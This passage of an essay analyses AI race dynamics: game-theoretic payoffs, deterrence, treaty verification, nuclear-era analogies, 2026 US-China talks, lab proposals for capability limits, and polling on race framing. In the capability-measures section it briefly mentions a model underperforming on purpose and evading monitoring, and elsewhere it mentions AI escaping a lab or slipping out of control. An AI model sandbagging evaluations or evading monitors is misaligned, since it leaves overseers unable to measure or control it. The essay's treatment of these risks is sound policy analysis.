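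The risks from different labs are probably partly independent and partly shared. Whether a lab loses control of its AI depends partly on its own care, so an extra lab adds danger, but labs use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. The more the danger comes from each project's own carelessness, the better Grace's informal approach looks, and the more publicity can achieve in a single country.

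Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, added that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. A government that believed this would put a much lower value on racing alone. But she also cites a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw a significant probability of an extremely bad outcome. If the people who build AI are split, two rival governments are unlikely to agree on p without much more persuasion.

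In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to persuade the hawks by starting from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race could start a war between great powers, end in loss of control of the AI, and undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is achievable.

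In the example, their claim means that p is above 20%. This is easier to defend if p includes the risk of war as well as rogue AI. If there is an 8% chance that the racers lose control of their AI and an independent 15% chance that the losing side attacks before it is too late, the combined risk is about 22%, although neither risk would exceed 20% alone. An official who dismisses rogue AI may still take the risk of a war over Taiwan seriously, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

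Still, Katzke and Futerman's first assumption also makes the prize bigger, so the danger must be greater before restraint becomes stable. Even in a trust dilemma, two rational states can stay in a race that both regret. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Self-interest is probably a better foundation than goodwill, but countries have to recognize at about the same time that a moratorium serves their interests.

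### Threats instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain rivals who don't trust each other, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States can already sabotage a rival's AI project, for example by cyberattack. If each expects the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance, neither has much reason to try. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

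In the race-or-hold example, suppose successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing. At a 10% chance of disaster, a one-in-four chance of successful sabotage lowers the racer's expected payoff from 4 to 3. Deterrence could therefore work without a signed agreement, even where the danger alone is too small to stop anyone from racing.

*Against racing to AGI* also treats deterrence as promising, especially if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close. But Dung and his co-author point out that threats can escalate into war. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. They doubt that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced work for a while.

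Deterrence requires some attention to AGI, because a state can't deter a project it hasn't noticed. But a government convinced that its rival is months from permanent dominance might attack on thin evidence. The more alarmed both sides are, the better their information has to be, and a good way to get it is through the kind of monitoring that a treaty would also need.

### What inspectors could check

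Large training runs are easier to monitor than most computing because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on such runs, some relying on the chips, some on separate equipment and some on people.

A chip could sign a certificate that records the work it has done. Inspectors could tap a data centre's network, record some of the traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. Sensors that measure power use could reveal undeclared computing. Staff who know about a secret project could report it to a whistleblower programme.

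None of these methods has to be perfect. If three independent methods each catch half of all cheats, a cheat has a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. In practice the chance would be higher, because a state able to fool one method might also fool another.

The verification methods would also take different amounts of time to set up. Whistleblower protection, visits and lists of who owns which chips need laws and staff but little new technology, so two willing governments could begin within months. Taps need equipment that both sides trust to detect cheating without leaking secrets. Certificates may have to wait until suitable chips have replaced older ones, which would take years. If AGI is two years away, an agreement would have to rely mainly on people. A longer timeline would give engineers time to build the rest, provided that someone starts funding the work now.

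*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, drafted for MIRI, that relies heavily on verification. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current, safe AI.

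The ban on research is much harder to check than the limit on training, because a few people can do research without using huge amounts of electricity. Yet their ideas could make a limit on computing power ineffective. If better algorithms made each unit of computing three times as effective every year, a training run at the legal limit would achieve nine times as much after two years. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or stop the research.

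Even a narrower rule needs a definition that companies can't evade. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they prefer to exempt some work so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety and outsiders keep access to the models. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss dangerous work. They would be willing to drop the exemptions for safety research and ordinary products if those proved too hard to judge.

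Labs could try some of this before any treaty exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would test human inspection on a small scale, though Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

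Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet. Publicity could help create it. Publicity might also lead indirectly to a tamper-proof sensor, by worrying a legislature enough to fund one.

### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb is the obvious historical test, because few technologies have ever had so much attention. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and send inspectors into every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

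The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the two countries didn't sign a major treaty on nuclear weapons until 1963.

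The attention Hiroshima drew to the bomb convinced many people that it needed international control, but it also led Stalin to urgently speed up his own bomb project two weeks later.

In 1946 everyone understood the prize, but building a bomb endangered the enemy much more than the builder. Restraint was therefore unstable without inspection, and the Soviet Union, a secretive dictatorship, didn't want inspectors. Someone also had to go first. Either other countries would open their laboratories while the Americans kept their bombs, or the Americans would disarm before anyone had checked on the Soviets. Many more newspaper articles about the horrors of atomic war would have solved neither problem.

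An agreement on AGI should be easier to reach than one on the bomb in two respects. No state has AGI yet, so none would have to give it up, and losing control of it would hurt the builder too. But the American lead in AI could cause the same kind of quarrel as the American monopoly on the bomb did. A treaty that froze AI at today's level would leave China permanently second, and Chinese diplomats might well ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

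The ozone layer is a happier comparison. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. Diplomats had signed a framework convention two months before the news broke, and chemical companies had some prospect of selling substitutes. Both cases fit the idea that attention does the most when the main thing missing is political will, though two cases don't prove a rule and ozone was a much cheaper problem to solve.

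### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have at least agreed to discuss the danger. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". It wasn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose.

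The White House said the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but called the subject artificial intelligence. Because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI, his use of the term isn't good evidence that he is worried about machines far smarter than people.

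The US and China moved quickly in November, at least in what was announced. On the 11th, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they would establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

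None of this limits how capable either country's AI can become. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering where Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together. Xi's request is encouraging, but China gives up little by making it, because the country that is behind has less to lose from rules on frontier AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American restrictions on AI chips to test the truce.

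The incident channel may be the most useful part. If one government tells the other that a model has escaped from a lab, both learn something about the danger, and each knows that the other has learned it. The race-or-hold example requires this kind of shared belief. But the governments would have to report embarrassing accidents to their main rival, which is hard to expect without rules about what they must report.

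In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, but neither can bind a state. In September 2026, Altman asked the Security Council for shared standards on the most advanced AI. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so a standard would still need both countries' agreement.

### A test between the labs

The leading American labs have also been trying to coordinate, and their attempt shows how hard it is to agree even on what to measure. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

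Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. A better model gives higher probability to the words that actually appear, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Before passing a limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also call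 it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

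First, loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In the race-or-hold example, a limit on loss would then be like an inspection that detects almost no violations. He also expects such a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

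Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they may be harder for an outsider to check. A model might perform badly on purpose, and a lab has to reveal a lot about its work to show how much AI contributes to it.

The exchange went fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI took a small risk, and Anthropic responded in kind within about two weeks. Rivals in a trust dilemma can build confidence through a series of modest disclosures like these. But a disclosure is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and neither lab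 has yet accepted a specific limit.

Two labs also can't make commitments for the rest of the industry. A law could bind every American developer, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set out five things such legislation should include. An American law would still leave out Chinese developers, so a long halt would depend on the American and Chinese governments.

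### How much is extra attention worth?

Extra attention should be worth the most when an agreement is possible but not assured. Take the race-or-hold example with a 30% chance of disaster. An agreement gives each state 3 instead of −2, a gain of 5. Suppose that a burst of publicity doubles the odds of an agreement, but that if there is still no agreement, it makes the race hotter and raises the chance of disaster from 30% to 32%. The results are then:

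| Chance of agreement before | Chance after | Change in each state's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | −0.15 |
| 10% | 18% | +0.25 |
| 50% | 67% | +0.77 |
| 90% | 95% | +0.23 |
| 99% | 99.5% | +0.02 |

The publicity breaks even when the chance of agreement starts at 4%. If it raised the chance of disaster by ten percentage points instead of two, it would break even at 20%. So the case for speaking out when agreement looks unlikely depends heavily on how much the publicity would intensify the race.

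This pattern assumes that publicity doubles the odds of an agreement. In 1946 it might not have changed them at all, because the obstacles were inspection and the order of disarmament. Publicity could also lower the odds. A campaign that portrays China as certain to cheat might halve them. If the chance of agreement began at 50%, it would then fall to 33% and leave each state worse off by more than 0.8. Careless publicity therefore also does the most harm when an agreement is possible but not assured, so campaigners who think a deal is close have more reason to be careful about what they say than those who think it is hopeless.

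When an agreement has almost no chance, the table probably understates the value of attention. It counts only the effect on one agreement, but a worried public might also get domestic rules or money for verification research. That research could raise the chance of an agreement from 1% to 20% by the time the next crisis makes leaders want one. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty knowing that nobody was ready to sign it, and a draft like that attracts far less attention from potential racers than a television campaign would.

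At the other end, a near-certain agreement may be worth little. Governments most easily sign promises that require nothing of them, and they can break stricter promises later. Attention could still matter a great deal if it pushes them to accept inspectors or stops them from quietly abandoning a treaty after a few years. The table doesn't reflect this because it treats every agreement as equally good and permanent.

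With Trump opposed to global rules, a US-China treaty limiting AI training still looks unlikely in the next year or two. A smaller deal on which incidents the two countries must report to each other looks much more achievable, since the channel for reporting them already exists in principle. Public pressure for that deal would also be less likely to cause panic than a general warning that AGI is about to decide the fate of the world.

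## Does attention mainly move cautious or aggressive actors?

Most people who hear that AGI may be near and dangerous seem to become more cautious. About 60% of the public supported the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, according to polling that Roussel and colleagues cite. No leading lab paused. Hardly any of those supporters could stop a training run, but a billionaire who decides to start a lab because of the same news can begin hiring within weeks.

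### Why the majority can lose

Suppose 100 investors read a warning about AGI. Ninety-nine decide to stay out of AI, and one puts $1 billion into a new lab. If the 99 had no money in AI to begin with, their caution takes nothing out of the race, so the warning makes the race $1 billion bigger even though it made nearly all its readers cautious.

A small number of cautious people can matter just as much if they have power. A worried president can require safety reviews, and a few dozen worried researchers can quit and leave a lab short of the staff it needs most. So the effect of a message depends on what its audience can do, how much of that they do, and how much they would have done anyway.

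Worry about AGI also doesn't always make people cautious. Someone can be terrified of it and still join the race because they are even more afraid of whoever would win without them.

Imagine that only one lab is building AGI, and a wealthy reader puts the chance of a disaster at 30%. She thinks a lab of her own would be more careful, with only a 10% chance. Competition would make both labs hurry, which adds five percentage points to each figure. If she has an even chance of winning, she expects the overall risk to fall from 30% to 25%, so she starts the lab. But if her lab is no more careful than the first, the risk rises to 35%.

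Another founder, who trusts neither lab, can now reason in the same way. He also thinks his lab would be 20 points safer than the others, and he has one chance in three of winning. Even after adding five points for the extra competition, he expects the risk to fall from 35% to 33%. If he too is wrong about his own lab, the risk rises to 40%. Both founders would tell a pollster that they were deeply concerned about AI, but their actions make them aggressive actors.

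### Szilard, Einstein and the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from Nazi Germany, tried secrecy before he tried a warning. Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, he suspected that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was also working on it, and he wrote to Joliot to suggest that they keep such results from the Germans. Scientists were used to holding back results until they were ready, partly to stop others from using a hint to make the next discovery first, but Szilard wanted much stricter secrecy. Joliot's group published a paper in *Nature* that spring (cited in *Scientists with a secret*, Physics Today).

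In the summer Szilard turned to the American government. He helped write a letter, which Albert Einstein signed in August, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The letter asked for faster research, and Roosevelt set up a committee in October.

The letter probably made less difference than its fame suggests. The committee began with $6,000, and the American programme grew quickly only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Within weeks of the discovery of fission, physicists in several countries had seen that a bomb might be possible, so the government would surely have heard from someone else. Szilard may have brought the American effort forward by some months, which could still matter in a war.

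Given what he knew in 1939, Szilard was right to fear a Nazi bomb. But Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilard organised a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms, but he couldn't stop the project he had helped start.

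The same fear seems to have moved the German government. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes a Nazi government in no hurry to use its physicists' work on the atom. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, later said that the government took more interest because it was worried about an American bomb. His account deserves some suspicion, since he wanted government money and envied the Americans their cyclotrons. Still, it fits Szilard's case well, because each government became interested when it thought the other might build a bomb first.

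### What silence gave away

By 1940 American physicists had started to withhold their work on fission, much as Szilard had wanted. The secrecy worked against Germany to some extent, but it also gave the Soviet Union a clue.

Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he got hold of foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. That September, the Soviet leadership ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on atomic energy and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

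Stalin's government already had better information than Flyorov's letter offered. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own physicists. Victor Maslov, a scientist in Kharkov, also appealed for the chance to work with the country's most qualified engineers, chemists and nuclear experts. The Soviet project would almost certainly have gone ahead even if no one had noticed the gap in the journals.

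The case still shows why keeping quiet is harder than it sounds. Talking about a danger can draw attention to it, which is Bostrom's attention hazard, but so can suddenly going silent. Silence reveals little only if it begins before anyone is paying attention. If well-known AI researchers all stopped discussing AGI now, a foreign intelligence service would wonder why, and it would have much more evidence than Flyorov did, because the labs' chip orders, job advertisements and products would still be visible.

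### A rival to Google

In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research. His answers to a survey at the time would have placed him among the most cautious people in the technology industry.

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit to hold the technology on behalf of the world. Two hours later Musk replied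 that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The two men founded OpenAI with several others that December. Most of the argument in Altman's email is about the danger of the wrong group winning the race, and it follows directly from his belief that nobody could stop the race. Someone who shared his fears but thought an agreement was possible would have had less reason to found a lab.

The email doesn't mention Bostrom. But a comment on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* says that Altman and Musk had both read his book *Superintelligence* and that each had met him at least once in 2015. Altman also praised the book on his blog in February 2015. So the book clearly helped shape their thinking, but that doesn't show that OpenAI wouldn't exist without it.

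Musk gives a different cause. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life, and that his concerns crystallised during that 2015 conversation (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI when he said this, and OpenAI replies that he left because he didn't get full control and that he now runs a competitor. The 2015 emails are better evidence than either account because Musk and Altman wrote them before their dispute began.

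Some rival to Google would probably have appeared within a few years even without *Superintelligence*. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, six months before the book came out, neural networks were improving quickly, and good researchers were already expensive. The book perhaps made the rival appear sooner and aim from the start at AGI rather than advertising or self-driving cars. In a June 2015 email listed by Tech Emails, Altman gave the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment. This was probably both a cautious plan to keep AGI out of the wrong hands and an ambitious plan that caution helped justify.

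Musk's money illustrates the problem with counting cautious people. In February 2016, Altman asked him for $60 million over three years, six times what Musk had given to safety research.

Fear of the wrong winner also turned the founders against each other. In September 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but they now also feared that Musk would, because the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman warned American intelligence officials that same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

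A few years after that, some of OpenAI's own researchers became alarmed by its pace and left to found Anthropic. Worry about Google had helped to produce OpenAI in a similar way. The pattern resembles the example of the two founders above, although nobody knows whether OpenAI and Anthropic raised the risk. They have brought a great deal of money into safety research, and the Google of 2015 might have been more careless without rivals to criticise it.

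### Two forecasts of AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*. Both treat AGI by 2027 as a serious possibility and say it could soon lead to machines far smarter than people, but they give very different advice about China.

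| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Essays that argue a case | A month-by-month scenario with two endings |
| If China gets AGI first | The free world may not survive | Fear of this drives the American lab to take reckless risks |
| Main danger of racing | America might lose | Both countries might lose control of AI |
| What America should do | Build computing and power plants on a trillion-dollar scale | Slow down and check whether its AI is safe |

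Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* treats controlling superhuman AI as an unsolved problem, and argues that a comfortable lead over China would give America time to work on it. A reader who accepts this argument would still conclude that America has to build the lead first.

The clearest documented response came from investors. Shortly after publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund of the same name, which mainly invests in chips, data centres and energy companies. Transformer puts its assets at more than $1.5 billion. The investors may have cared only about his forecast, since chips would become more valuable whether or not America should race. Much of the money would have gone into similar shares without him, and buying existing shares doesn't directly pay for new data centres. So the fund shows that investors acted on the essays, but the essays added far less to the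 race than its assets suggest.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its Manhattan Project-style programme in November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. The essays also look forward to a national project, but the commission may not have got the idea from them. Altman had used the same comparison in 2017, and a national commission chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had called in 2021 for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because officials thought that the first country to reach AGI might dominate permanently. Members of the US-China commission also had plenty of reasons to worry about China before they read anything about AGI.

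*AI 2027*, which warns about an AI race, also reached Vice President JD Vance, who told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance still saw the decision mainly as a race, saying he didn't know because China might not pause too.

His answer echoes a step in the *AI 2027* scenario. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical essay that calls the scenario science fiction, quotes a passage in which the people in charge feel they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. This leads to disaster in the "Race" ending, while things turn out wonderfully in the "Slowdown" ending. Readers can accept the argument for keeping ahead of China without being persuaded that racing ends in disaster.

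The comparison is too small to settle much. The two works came out under different presidents, and their audiences were different but overlapping. It does suggest that an author's advice somewhat influences who responds. For example, nobody seems to have used *AI 2027* to raise a billion dollars. But when a work reaches officials who focus on threats from China, they don't reliably take up its advice.

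### The caution frame and the competition frame

*How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes a caution frame and a competition frame. People in the caution frame worry about haste, so they want countries to coordinate and less money to go into the race. People in the competition frame want to help the right government or company develop AGI first.

He ranks misaligned AI as the worst way the transition could go, followed by a world in which rival powers with very advanced technology furiously try to outpace or attack each other. Negotiated rules are better, and the best outcome is enough cooperation to delay irreversible steps until people have had time to think. Winning the race helps only if the winner then behaves well, whereas caution helps with every step up the ranking.

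Even so, he expects competition to attract more people than it should. People enjoy helping the good side beat the bad side, and are too sure they know which side is good. Persuading everybody to wait lacks the money and excitement of speeding up a favoured lab. It is also easier to imagine falling behind a frightening rival than losing control of a machine, an idea many people associate with *The Terminator*.

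Karnofsky gives the competition frame serious weight. How much it deserves depends on how hard it is to make AI do what its makers intend. If that is easy, the winner will get what it wants, so it matters a lot who wins. If it is very hard, whoever wins may lose control of it. He cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the danger ranged from under 5% to over 95%. An official who hears both extremes from experts can pick whichever supports the policy he already prefers.

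People in the competition and caution frames can also support the same policy. Restricting China's access to chips looks like competition, but somebody in the caution frame might support it to give America a big enough lead to slow down safely. According to Transformer, people and organisations with ties to the study of catastrophic risk helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of those organisations. It is hard to say whether these actors were cautious or aggressive, because their motive may have been caution, but China's leaders had good reason to see the policy as part of a race.

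Describing AI as a race has its own dangers. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. Both could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They ask what researchers can do about this, and look for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge project's essays think the power of the race story depends less on whether it is true than on its potential to be self-fulfilling.

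American talk of winning an AI race may silence cautious people abroad even if it persuades no one else to race. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, shortly after the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at a meeting is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, because an adviser who recommends restraint looks naive when a rival country has announced that it is racing.

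### Who gets to choose the frame

A campaigner who presents news about AGI as a reason for caution can't stop others from presenting it differently, and some of them have much more money and a direct interest in the result.

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 an advocacy group funded by Meta said in advertisements that America was in an AI race with China, and the group's chief executive complained that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race story constrains ambition at home and reduces international efforts to toothless statements. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat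 China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

People can accept the argument for racing without believing that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology. Both served an administration that described AI as a race and wanted fewer rules. Keeping AGI out of the news wouldn't have made them cautious, because the race they wanted to win didn't depend on AGI.

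Officials can see AI as a competition without publicity about AGI, although such publicity can raise the stakes. Biden's officials worried about who would reach AGI first and restricted chip sales. Trump's officials wanted to spread American technology, and some of them preferred to sell chips to China. If one of these officials came to believe in AGI, he might become more careful about safety, or he might pursue the same race more urgently and support less trade.

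### An experiment on 2,000 Americans

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several ways of describing the AI race. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix A*). All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, and were then randomly assigned to one of four groups (full texts in *Appendix B*).

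| Group | What else they read | Whom it quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Nobody |
| Nationalism | America should invest much more to stay ahead of China | A security official, on China's "Manhattan Project" |
| War risks | Both countries may rush out military AI that they can't control, and cause a catastrophe | Elon Musk, on AI competition as the likeliest cause of a third world war |
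| Common humanity | The same warning | Stephen Hawking, on AI as possibly the worst event in history, but also a potential force for good |

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

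Only the text about the risks of war clearly changed readers' views, reducing support for military investment by 27%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. That figure is hard to interpret because answers ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and a percentage means little on a scale with zero in the middle. If it means 0.27 points, the effect was equivalent to about one reader in four moving down one step, such as from "somewhat agree" to neutral. None of the texts measurably increased support for cooperation.

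The war-risks and common-humanity groups read the same warning and differed only in the quotation. The first group read Musk saying that the competition is the danger, and the second read Hawking saying that AI is dangerous but could do a lot of good. The gap between their responses hints that people turn against racing more when they hear that racing itself could kill them than when they hear a general warning about AI. But the gap could be partly chance, and readers may have reacted differently to Musk and Hawking themselves.

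Many respondents saw no conflict between talking to China and building up arms. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 (−1 would mean that the more people liked one policy, the less they liked the other). Among those who had read about the risk of war, the correlation was −0.12. A campaign can therefore win broad support for talks without reducing support for an arms build-up, unless it explains that one makes the other harder.

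The nationalist text had no clear effect either. However, even the control group had just read that China was investing billions in surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, which may already have caused most of the harm. The experiment also took place in 2018, asked about military AI rather than AGI, and recorded people's opinions a minute or two after they read the text.

### What the newer polls add

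In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% favoured developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was developing these weapons, support rose to 53%, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25%.

Polls about AI in general seem to show more support for caution. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that America might lose its lead over China as a result. In June, 43% of the adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) thought it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI. An earlier survey,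 RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, found more enthusiasm for American leadership.

These results can all be true because many Americans, like Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, want their country to be both careful and first, and their answers depend on which wish the question brings to mind. Questions about weapons, unlike those about regulating chatbots, probably also make people think of an attack.

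Americans are also three times as likely to say China is ahead in AI as to say America is, although many told Pew they weren't sure. Most experts think America is ahead. Someone who wrongly believes America is behind has more reason to hear a warning about AGI as a call to catch up. A campaigner could reduce this risk by mentioning that America is in the lead.

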